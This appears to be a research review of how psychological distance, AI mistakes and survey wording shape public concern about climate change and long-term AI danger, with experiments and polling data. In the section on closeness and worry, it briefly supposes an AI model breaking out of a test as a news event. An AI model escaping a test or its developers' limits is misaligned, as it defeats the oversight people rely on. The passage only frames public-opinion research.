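The two groups of students reached their judgments differently. In the near group, the more frightened people were, the more likely they thought harmful consequences were. In the distant group, fear made no clear difference, but the more sceptical people were about climate change, the less likely they thought harmful consequences were. This is roughly what construal level theory predicts if fear is an immediate, concrete reaction and scepticism is an abstract set of beliefs. But the experiment was small,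 and a check found no difference in how concretely or abstractly the two texts made people think. The two groups also answered different risk questions, one about the UK and the other about the world.

The second experiment tried to separate cause from correlation by varying fear as well as distance. Its 330 participants, all UK residents, read a text that was more heavily localised or globalised than in the first experiment and watched one of two videos about climate change. The frightening video had dramatic music, a car swept away by a flood and dead cattle on parched land. The calmer one showed a parked car with water up to its lights and living sheep. If nearness makes people rely on fear, the frightening video should have had more effect on people who read the local text, but it did not. The earlier pattern reappeared only when the researchers used the fear participants reported, which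 may reflect their temperament rather than what they had just seen. The second experiment did not test scepticism in this way, so the finding about scepticism comes only from the 80 students.

The local text directly raised participants' ratings of the risks to themselves and their area, which were 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.31 for those who read the global text, a difference of about 0.25 SD. It did not raise their ratings of risks to the rest of the world or their support for climate policy (3.37 against 3.36). With about 165 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect on policy support, but a large one is very unlikely.

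### A test in 63 countries

Small experiments can easily miss small effects, so a larger test is useful. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 techniques that experts had proposed for encouraging climate action, including one that aimed to reduce psychological distance. The study analysed answers from 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant completed one randomly chosen exercise or, in the control group, read a literary passage.

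Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it the most of the 11 techniques. Belief included agreeing that climate change "poses a serious threat to humanity". The increase was only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, with a probable range of 1.6 to 2.9, but average belief was already about 86, which left little room for it to rise. The technique had the most effect on people who were uncertain, and it also increased belief among people who started out fairly sceptical.

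It also increased support for climate policy, though mainly among people who already believed in climate change to some extent. Another technique, writing a letter to a member of a future generation, raised support the most, by 2.6 points.

To measure behaviour, Vlasceanu and colleagues offered participants a tedious task of searching pages of numbers for particular combinations. Each completed page paid for a real tree, up to eight. People who had done the distance exercise planted fewer trees than the control group, and none of the 11 techniques led people to plant more trees than the control group did.

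The drop in tree planting may have little to do with distance. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five techniques appeared to increase tree planting, but reducing distance was not one of them. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that describing the consequences more vividly could make people feel that planting a few trees is futile. If so, the same vividness could increase concern and reduce effort. The experiment does not show whether participants were discouraged or tired.

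### Is distance the right explanation?

Some critics doubt that distance was ever the main obstacle. Van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed opinion polls in 2023 and, according to Keller, found that many people, perhaps most, already see climate change as close. In the British survey of 2010, 41% of respondents thought Britain was already feeling the effects, and about 53% expected their own area to be affected. A message can't do much to make a danger feel closer to people who think it has already arrived. Van Valkengoed and colleagues also argue that seeing climate change as distant does not necessarily make people less willing to act.

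Keller's review covered 84 studies, including 51 experiments, with more than 81,000 participants in total. Feeling closer to the danger only sometimes went with greater willingness to act, and the experiments rarely found a direct effect on behaviour or policy support. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers on the Pacific Crest Trail, also concludes that little evidence shows reducing distance works on its own.

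Keller attributes part of the inconsistency to differences in methods. "The distant future" meant ten years from now in one experiment and the end of the century in another, and a "distant" place could be a single foreign country or the entire globe. The messages also did not always change how distant climate change felt. Of 23 experiments that described near or distant effects and then checked for this change, 13 changed every kind of distance they targeted, and seven changed only some.

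The four dimensions don't always move together either, although construal level theory treats them as linked. In questions they sent to experts, British schoolchildren tended to treat the present effects of climate change as far away and its future effects as nearby. A message that made climate change feel closer in time to these children might therefore also make it feel farther away in place.

Some experiments avoid part of this confusion by changing how distant a fixed time or place feels without changing the facts. For example, researchers asked people to mark a year on a timeline. The year was close to the present on the page if the line ran to 2085, but far from it if the line ended in 2025. People who used the longer line said the year felt nearer. Similar experiments made the Maldives feel closer to Americans by showing the route there on a zoomed-out map. Felt distance therefore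 depends partly on presentation, but changing it this way has had mixed effects on willingness to act.

Construal level theory itself is also open to doubt. Keller cites a 2022 reanalysis of the published experiments on the theory that corrected for *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and leave out null ones. After the correction, the effects were much smaller or absent. The theory may therefore work badly for other topics too, not just climate change.

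### Letters and stories written with AI

Generative AI lets researchers write a different message for every participant, which might make a distant danger feel closer than a leaflet can. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,654 American parents. All of them learned about 2050 with and without strong climate policies. Some read a plain policy report, others read an AI-generated letter from a stranger living in 2050, and others read a letter that appeared to come from their own child as an adult, with details such as the child's name and home.

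Both letters raised parents' empathy for people living in 2050 by more than half a point on the researchers' scale. But neither letter clearly changed support for climate policy or donations to a tree-planting charity, and the letter from the reader's own child did no better than the stranger's. The letters also barely changed the researchers' two measures of distance, which were whether parents thought climate change would mostly affect strangers and how uncertain they thought its effects were.

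An unexpected side effect may help explain this. Parents who read a letter thought the good future was less likely than parents who read the report did. They may have cared more about the future but become less hopeful about saving it. This result is somewhat uncertain because the analysis included only parents who had read about both futures, and more of them came from the report group (659) than from the stranger group (515) or the child group (480). If the letters put some parents off reading, the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

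In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people help write a story about themselves. Their system asks participants about their lives, uses the answers to write the story's opening, and suggests the next few words whenever a participant pauses. Participants can accept or ignore each suggestion. In the first experiment, with 1,007 participants, those who used the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In the second, with 894 participants, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted an ordinary day.

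In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same broad subject, and the other used the machine to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the treatment group scored than each comparison group, in standard deviations.

| Topic and comparison group | Felt closeness | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
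| Science funding, unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security, expert-written story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security, unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The machine made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes to satellite security much more than attitudes to science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because fewer people had firm opinions about satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's political views predicted their attitudes to it more strongly. In the science-funding experiment, the effect on attitudes was also concentrated among people who knew little about the subject. The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differed in other ways, including the questions that measured attitudes.

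The participants' comments suggest that vividness has limits. The most common substantive complaint about the satellite story was that it was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their imaginary medical problems that they lost sight of science funding as a policy question. A vivid story about losing control of AI would face both risks and would probably strike even more people as science fiction.

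The As-If Machine is the strongest evidence here that a short exercise can make an unfamiliar danger feel close. It is weaker evidence about concern, because the researchers did not ask directly how worried people were and measured the effects immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether they lasted. The closest measure of concern was how important people thought satellite security was, which was 0.50 SD higher after the exercise than after the expert-written story.

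### Feeling closer, worrying more and supporting action

A message can change how close a danger feels, how much people worry about it, or how much they support action against it without changing the other two. Using the As-If Machine made science funding feel much more relevant than unrelated writing did, but support for it hardly rose. Brügger and colleagues' local text raised people's sense of personal risk but not their willingness to act. In the same experiment, people who watched the frightening video were more afraid, but they rated the risks no higher than people who watched the calm one.

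In the British survey, concern statistically accounted for most of the association between how distant climate change seemed and people's willingness to save energy. This fits the idea that nearness makes people worry and worry makes them act, but the result would look the same if already worried people both saw climate change as near and were willing to save energy.

The As-If Machine shows how misleading such a calculation can be. The correlation between closeness and attitudes implied that the extra closeness would raise support for science funding by 0.33 SD compared with unrelated writing, but support rose by about 0.10 SD. Either something else about the exercise reduced support, or closeness influences attitudes less than the correlation suggests.

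For AI, this means that evidence about how close a danger feels, how worried people are, or what they would accept to reduce it can't stand in for evidence about the other two. If a model broke out of a test and the news made loss of control feel closer, researchers would still need to ask people how worried they are and whether they would accept a sacrifice, such as slower access to new AI products, to reduce the danger. A rise in worry would be weak grounds for predicting a rise in willingness to make that sacrifice.

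Familiar AI harms are also less closely related to long-term AI danger than local climate harms are to distant ones. A local flood and a flood on another continent can both result from the same warming, so a message about the local one is still about the same danger. The AI harms closest to most people, such as an invented court case or a faked video of a relative, differ in kind from losing control of a very capable system. In the second experiment by Brügger and colleagues, the local text raised people's estimates of local risks but did not change their estimates of distant ones. If people respond to AI in the same way, stories about familiar AI harms may make them more worried about those harms but not about long-term AI danger. A control failure is a better candidate for making that danger feel closer, because it is a small example of the same kind of problem.

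## What do people infer about an AI system's abilities from its mistakes?

A chatbot's silly mistake can make long-term AI danger seem remote only if people take the mistake as a sign of what the system can do. To test whether they do, researchers usually show people an AI's errors, then ask them to predict how well it will do on other tasks or let them decide whether to use it.

### Why easy mistakes look so bad

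When people judge one another, they are right to give more weight to mistakes on easy tasks than to mistakes on hard ones. Suppose a new colleague is equally likely to be strong or weak at arithmetic, and that strong people get 99% of easy sums and 60% of hard sums right, while weak people get 80% and 20% right. The table uses these invented figures to show how a single answer should change your opinion of the colleague.

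| The colleague's answer | Strong people who answer this way | Weak people who answer this way | Chance that the colleague is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard sum, right | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Easy sum, right | 99% | 80% | 55% |
| Hard sum, wrong | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Easy sum, wrong | 1% | 20% | 5% |

If you thought there was a 50% chance that a colleague was strong at arithmetic before you saw any of their answers, they may well still be strong after an error on a hard sum, but an error on an easy sum almost rules it out.

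Dreyfuss and Raux think people reason about AI in the same way, and that they judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for a person. They call this habit *human projection* and describe it with a formula:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

The degree of projection, λ, is 0 for someone who knows exactly what is hard for the AI and 1 for someone who assumes that the same things are hard for AI and people. Suppose a problem has a difficulty of 10 out of 100 for people and 50 for an AI. Someone whose λ is 0.75 will estimate its difficulty for the AI at 20, so if the AI gets it wrong, it will look to them like a failure on an easy task.

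Projecting human difficulty onto AI misleads people because what is hard for humans often differs from what is hard for AI, a mismatch known as Moravec's paradox. For example, ChatGPT's miscounting of letters was weak evidence of how it would do in a business-school exam. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias, since someone who knows little about how AI works may have no better starting point than human abilities. Unlike attribute substitution, projection is an inference, though from a doubtful premise.

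### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to maths problems

Dreyfuss and Raux tested their idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test. They measured how hard each problem was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong, then gave the same problems to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults, and failed about as often on problems people found easy as on those they found hard.

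The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's performance gave it, on average, about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. A separate group predicted the performance of a random person, and their estimates fell more steeply, from 85% to 30%. Part of the difference seems to come from a belief that machines are better than people at maths in general. Among the participants with the highest opinion of the random person, estimates fell at almost the same rate as they did for ChatGPT.

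Next, each participant saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and revised a prediction about another. As expected, failures on easy problems lowered predictions more than failures on hard ones. The average difficulty was 9 for the easy failures and 77 for the hard ones, and the researchers' estimate implies that this difference changed predictions by only about 5 percentage points. Difficulty mattered more than twice as much after a success, with correct answers to hard problems raising predictions much more than correct answers to easy ones.

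This asymmetry weakens the idea that silly mistakes lead people to dismiss AI, since impressive feats may change opinions more. But the experiment may have understated the effect of easy failures, because participants always made predictions about one of the hardest problems. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that a failure may affect people's predictions more when the tasks are similar. An error on an easy sum may not seem very relevant to a hard algebra problem.

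### Does experience correct the mistake?

If people projected only because they were unfamiliar with AI, they should stop after seeing enough of an AI's work. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 maths problems, one at a time. For each problem, participants chose a person or an AI to solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were at grade-school level, where people succeeded 78% of the time and the AI 66%. The other half were at high-school level, where people succeeded 23% of the time and the AI still 66%. Participants then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best strategy, choosing people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, would give about 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using the AI throughout.

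Some participants used an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others used a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for every problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group, and 55% made the best choice, compared with 73%. A human-like appearance seems to encourage projection, and 60 rounds of feedback did not remove it.

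These groups had only 59 and 58 people. In a larger first sample of 309, fewer people also used the AI for everything when it looked like a black box, but the share making the best choice did not rise. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they told the second sample the school level of each kind of problem.

The typical error in this experiment was overconfidence. Participants who saw the AI beat people at hard problems trusted it with easy ones too. According to the researchers' mathematical model, someone who reasons entirely this way will end up using AI either for everything or for nothing, because they see it beat people at one kind of task and conclude that it is better overall. As AI improves, they start using it too late and then use it for too much. The model describes decisions to use AI, and nobody has tested whether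 it also fits opinions about danger. If it did, many people would dismiss AI for years and then become concerned quite suddenly rather than gradually.

### Errors that no person would make

An error can also look bad because it is strange. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on an American parenting website that matches each question to an answer people have already checked. Its mistakes are therefore good answers to the wrong question. Asked which car seat brand to buy, for example, Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but the first is a misunderstanding a person might have.

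The researchers searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs like this, and had parents rate how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand in the same way. Then 905 parents and expecting parents saw three good answers followed by two useless ones, which were more reasonable mistakes for half the participants and less reasonable ones for the other half. Both groups lost confidence in the chatbot, but the drop in its estimated accuracy was 80% larger after the less reasonable mistakes, and the drop in trust was 75% larger.

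The two groups also behaved differently. At the end, participants could take a link to the chatbot or to a list of parenting articles. In the group that saw reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% in the other group. In the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. That is about 15 people against 6, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

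This is good evidence that people judge a mistake by how foolish it would be in a person as well as by how much it inconveniences them. But it concerns only one product, and the researchers did not ask the parents whether Dewey's confusion about car seats had changed their opinion of other AI systems.

### Bidding for a tool that makes mistakes

The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues tested a similar prediction with money at stake. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten project-planning diagrams. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, with all the failures on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

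To measure how much people would rely on the tool, the researchers then asked them to bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams. A successful diagram earned $0.50. For each diagram, participants stated the most they would pay, and a computer drew a random price. Those who had bid at least that much paid the random price and used the tool. This rewards honest bids, because bidding too high risks paying more than the chance is worth and bidding too low risks missing a bargain. Ignoring any dislike of risk, a person who bids $0.25 thinks the tool has about a 50% chance of success.

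The researchers registered four hypotheses before collecting the data.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More errors lower bids | Supported: average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five |
| Errors on easy diagrams lower bids more than errors on hard ones | Not supported: $0.23 against $0.25, a gap that chance could explain |
| The gap between easy and hard errors is wider when there are several errors | Not supported |
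| Errors on easy diagrams lower bids at least as much as two extra errors on hard ones, give or take $0.05 | Supported for three easy errors against five hard ones, narrowly missed for one against three |

The partial support for the fourth hypothesis means little because the test was easy to pass. Its margin of five cents was almost as large as the six-cent difference between one error and five errors.

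Two other results fit better with the idea that easy mistakes matter more. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the experiment, and errors on easy diagrams lowered these ratings significantly more than errors on hard ones. In an unplanned analysis of people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five errors on easy diagrams also lowered bids much more than five errors on hard ones. After five easy errors, this group bid nine cents less than people who follow AI closely. This matches the complaint that casual users dismiss AI because of silly errors, but it needs a new study designed to test it.

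The two teams' results conflict less than they first seem to. In the maths experiment, too, the difficulty of a failed problem had only a small effect on predictions. Participants in the diagram experiment saw ten attempts and a summary of the results, and people who know a tool's overall error rate have less reason to guess its ability from one embarrassing failure. Anthis and colleagues also argue that people will rely on an odd tool if its limits are clear. People readily use pocket calculators, for example, even though they are useless for anything but arithmetic. If they are right, a mistake harms an AI's reputation most when people can't tell what else might go wrong.

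### How far does one answer carry?

A mistake could change what people expect of an AI on every other task, or only on very similar ones. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets covering subjects from mathematics to law.

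People generalise selectively from an AI system's answers. When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. To collect enough cases in which people did, the researchers had to train a program to pick promising pairs, and they ended up with 18,972 examples. In one illustration they give, someone expects a model that can do college physics to manage elementary maths too, but draws no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature. Similarly, a miscounted letter may lower people's opinion of a chatbot's spelling without affecting whether they think AI could plan a cyberattack.

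An older study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, seems to conflict with this, because it found that people expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others. Its 203 participants answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths, and estimated how many another person or an AI had got right. Without feedback, they expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 points on average, and another person to beat it by 0.8. Most participants who received feedback adjusted their estimates within four to six sets, but even after 16 sets they rated accurate AIs about 0.6 points higher than people who had done about equally well. The study took place in January 2023, with early language models and only weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so these high expectations may be specific to that period.

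Both findings can be true. People may start by assuming that an AI is about equally good at everything, and a single answer may be too little evidence to change that. In that case, one viral mistake would matter less than a general impression built up over months. It is also unclear how far such an impression extends, because neither study included questions about systems that do not yet exist. A different system twenty years from now is arguably further from today's chatbot than Japanese literature is from physics.

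Vafa and colleagues also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a larger model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a smaller one on the questions people choose to give it, because people can overestimate the larger model more after a short conversation.

### Do people give up on machines that make mistakes?

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. According to Anthis and colleagues, people stop using fairly simple tools after even minor errors, and judge a tool more harshly than a human adviser who makes the same mistake. If this applied to all AI, any visible failure would lower people's opinion of it.

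Some later experiments found the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. The result depends on whether the task seems objective or a matter of taste, whether people can override the algorithm, and whether the researchers describe the algorithm as a novice or an expert. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain both patterns, because it makes people too pessimistic when an AI fails an easy task and too optimistic when it succeeds at a hard one. Much of the older evidence comes from studies of tools that give a yes-or-no recommendation or pick from a list, and Anthis and colleagues doubt how far it applies to chatbots that write whole documents.

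People can also fail to notice an AI's mistakes, in which case the mistakes neither reassure nor alarm them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) gives examples from earlier research. Incorrect AI advice has led radiologists to abandon diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. In a 2025 trial, experienced software developers expected the AI tools of the time to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards the developers still believed they had saved time.

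People may abandon a tool because it seems stupid or because it seems unsafe, so a fall in use can't show whether concern has risen or fallen.

### Which dangers people see in real failures

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey that asked 960 Americans directly about risks. Each participant read about one of 24 everyday situations involving a fictional chatbot called Waso, many of them adapted from real incidents. In one, Waso suggests a recipe containing nuts for a guest with a nut allergy. In another, an owner asks for help with a dog's diarrhoea, and Waso recommends putting the dog down.

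About half the participants read only the situation and had to imagine what might go wrong, while the others also read what did go wrong. Those who imagined a failure mostly thought of poor-quality answers (27.8% of responses) or hallucinations (26.7%). Both groups then described a possible consequence, which depended largely on the situation. It was bodily injury for the recipe and the spread of false beliefs for a trivia quiz. People named much the same risks whether or not they had read about the failure. So a specific failure seems to make people think about the immediate harm it could do in that situation rather than about wider dangers.

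Before the scenarios, Li and colleagues also asked about the impact of generative AI in general. The most common worries were job losses (12.8%), environmental damage (11.6%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%), while 42.9% of answers were entirely positive. Li and colleagues do not discuss loss of control or human extinction among the risks in their results. This is weak evidence that participants had no such fears, because most of the questions were about the consequences of one ordinary situation, and none of the 24 situations involved an AI that broke out of its developers' limits. The sample was also unusual, since 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey.

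When asked who should deal with AI's potential harms, 48.9% of participants mentioned governments and regulators, 46.7% mentioned AI companies, and only 11.6% mentioned users. Many people therefore seem to think companies and governments ought to control these harms. This belief is one of the conditions for an AI failure raising wider concerns about how AI is developed.

### The missing experiment

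These studies measured how accurate people expected an AI to be, how much they trusted or relied on it, and which risks they named. None of them showed people capability failures and then measured their concern about long-term AI danger. The evidence therefore covers only opinions of today's systems, and the idea that silly mistakes reassure people about the future is a guess.

A direct test would probably need to be large. Suppose people rate an AI 5 points lower out of 100 after seeing it fail at an easy task than after seeing it fail at a hard one, roughly the gap that Dreyfuss and Raux found. Suppose also that a quarter of that gap carries over to what people expect of AI in 2045. Expectations would then differ by 1.25 points between the two groups. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is an effect of 0.05 SD, and researchers would need more than 6,000 people in each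 group for an 80% chance of detecting it. In the maths experiment, 425 people saw ChatGPT fail.

Comparing people who see a series of foolish errors with people who see none should produce a larger difference, so that study could use fewer participants. But if it had only a few hundred and found no effect, we would learn very little about whether one exists.

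## How worried is the public about long-term AI danger?

Opinion polls are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they cover the years in which people became familiar with AI's flaws. Pollsters asked people about AI before most had used a chatbot, again when ChatGPT became famous, and regularly after that. If seeing these flaws makes people less worried about long-term AI danger, that worry should have fallen over this period.

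### General concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people each year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
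|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, more concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| All adults, more excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Ages 18–29, more concerned | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 50–64, more concerned | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period in which millions of people first tried ChatGPT. The average has barely changed since, because opposite shifts in two age groups roughly cancel out. Adults under 30 are 13 points more concerned than in 2023, and those aged 50 to 64 are 12 points less concerned.

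Pew's question is about everyday life, so the series can't show how many people have long-term AI danger in mind. A parent who dislikes homework written by chatbots and someone who fears human extinction could both choose "more concerned". Because the question compares concern with enthusiasm, people can also join the "more concerned" group by losing enthusiasm without becoming any more afraid.

In a yearly survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University, by contrast, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Among adults under 30, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

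### Concern about extinction

In April 2023 YouGov, another polling company, asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That share fell to 43% in November (YouGov 2023), 39% the following March (YouGov 2024) and 36% at the end of 2024, the lowest in the series. It then rose to 37% in March 2025 (YouGov 2025), 43% in June (YouGov 2025) and 45% in a poll that ended on 2 April 2026 (YouGov 2026).

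The table puts these figures beside two other answers, which YouGov's reports give from 2024 onwards.

| Poll | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect AI's effect on society to be negative | Do not trust AI to give accurate information |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | | |
| November 2023 | 43% | | |
| March 2024 | 39% | 42% | 45% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 34% | 40% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% | 42% |
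| June 2025 | 43% | 47% | 50% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 46% | 45% |

Most of these polls questioned about 1,100 people and have a margin of error of about 4 points, so a gap of less than 5 or 6 points between two of them may be due to chance. The fall from 46% to 36% and the recovery to 45% are too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 43% to 45%, by itself, is not evidence of a change.

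The questionnaire could have inflated the first figure. In the original April 2023 poll of 20,810 adults, the question about extinction came after one about pausing AI development, which mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Readers complained, and YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people that month. It moved the question about a pause later, listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Again, 46% were concerned. The order of the questions was therefore not the reason, but news coverage may have affected both results, since the polls took place soon after a widely reported open letter had called for the pause.

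### Did flawed chatbots reassure people?

The fall in concern about extinction fits the claim that flawed chatbots reassure people. It happened while AI use was growing. The share of Americans who used AI tools rose from 51% to 59% between March and December 2024, and many of the new users must have run into hallucinations and silly mistakes.

The timing fits less well than it seems to. General concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, but concern about extinction fell only afterwards, and YouGov's American series began too late to show what happened when ChatGPT arrived. A British series covers that period. YouGov (2023) asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, and no other cause gained support in those last 15 months. More Britons therefore named AI as a threat to human survival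 in the period when they first encountered chatbots and their flaws. YouGov attributes the rise to the fame of programs like ChatGPT and to experts' public warnings about extinction.

Publicity could also explain the later fall in concern. If the warnings of spring 2023 raised concern because they were on people's minds, concern would have faded with the headlines, just as the effect of a warm day on climate opinion fades. Chatbots' mistakes and people's opinion of AI's abilities need not have played any part.

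The last column of the table gives another reason to doubt that AI's mistakes reassure people. People who don't trust AI to give accurate information have presumably noticed its mistakes or heard about them. If mistakes were reassuring, concern about extinction should be low when distrust is high, but the two mostly rose and fell together. Between March and June 2025, distrust rose from 42% to 50% and concern about extinction from 37% to 43%. The share of people who expected AI to harm society also rose. All three answers may partly reflect how people felt about AI in general at the time. However, these are national averages, so the people who became more distrustful may not be the ones who became more worried.

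Comparisons between people also provide little evidence that using AI is reassuring. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. At the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. But age may explain much of these differences. Young adults use AI more, and in the 2023 poll 60% of people under 30 were concerned about extinction, twice the share among people over 65.

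Three years later that age gap had vanished. In the spring of 2026, 43% of people under 30 were concerned about extinction, as were 44% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults had become much less worried about extinction while, according to Pew, becoming more worried about AI in daily life. Because young adults use AI the most, this is the best polling evidence that familiarity makes the distant danger seem less real. The evidence is still weak, because the two age groups in the 2026 poll contained only 283 and 209 people, and familiarity does not explain why older people became more worried. Young people may also have turned their attention to jobs. Pew found that the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

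In its 2026 poll, YouGov listed 22 skills and asked how AI compares with professionals now and how it will compare in ten years. The two sets of answers were similar. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better than people and 28% expected it to be better in a decade. For writing novels the figures were 13% and 17%, and for translation they fell from 47% to 45%. The largest increase for any skill was nine points, for diagnosing illness. People seem to expect the AI of 2036 to be much like today's, as we might predict from the students who estimated a product from its first few steps. Some respondents may have repeated their earlier answers to save effort. Also, 54% in the same poll said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, which is hard to reconcile with such modest forecasts.

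These poll series can't show what caused the changes, because chatbots, deepfakes, layoffs and warnings about AI all reached the public at about the same time. To find the cause, a pollster would need to question the same people repeatedly and record what they had seen AI do. Even simple trends are hard to find because long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026).

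### How the question changes the answer

The share of people worried about AI and human survival can be three quarters or one in sixteen, depending on the question. Three further polls help show the range. YouGov surveyed Americans in August 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and Britons in December 2025. The third poll surveyed 3,008 registered American voters for the magazine The Argument, whose director of political data, Jain (2026), describes it in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

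| What people agreed to | Where and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | Britain, December 2025 | 75% |
| Government should have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI | Britain, 2023 | 64% |
| They are concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | US, March–April 2026 | 45% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | US, April 2023 | 44% |
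| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | US, August 2025 | 16% |
| AI is one of their two most important issues | US voters, May–June 2026 | 6% |

Some of the differences come from what people are asked. A "threat" that AI "could eventually" pose is much milder than human extinction. People can also want a contingency plan without being very worried, and 62% of Britons wanted one for meteorites too. When people can name only three causes of extinction, AI competes with nuclear war, which 55% of Americans chose, and climate change, which 34% chose.

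"Concerned" is also ambiguous. People who say they are very concerned about the possibility of extinction may mean that it is likely, or only that it would be terrible. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, almost equal shares of Americans called extinction from AI likely and said they were concerned about it. The gap was larger for an act of God, which 62% thought was at least somewhat likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about.

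Naming a danger makes people more concerned, even when this is illogical. In the same poll, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, but 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a general one that includes it. So when a pollster names AI as a possible cause of extinction, some of the concern people report may be a response to the question's wording.

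People also tend to find things "likely" when they judge them one at a time. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo, most respondents called it likely that AI would destroy humanity one day (Android Central, 2025). Yet 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. These answers could be consistent, because an AI weapon could kill everyone without being smarter than humans. If the answers are sincere, many people who doubt that AI will outsmart humans still expect it to cause a catastrophe. That undermines one step in the claim that silly mistakes reassure people, the step from doubting AI's intelligence to worrying less about its danger.

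Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Gallup's figure for a similar question was 39%, but Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that. Both figures had risen in a year, Quinnipiac's by 11 points and Gallup's by 8.

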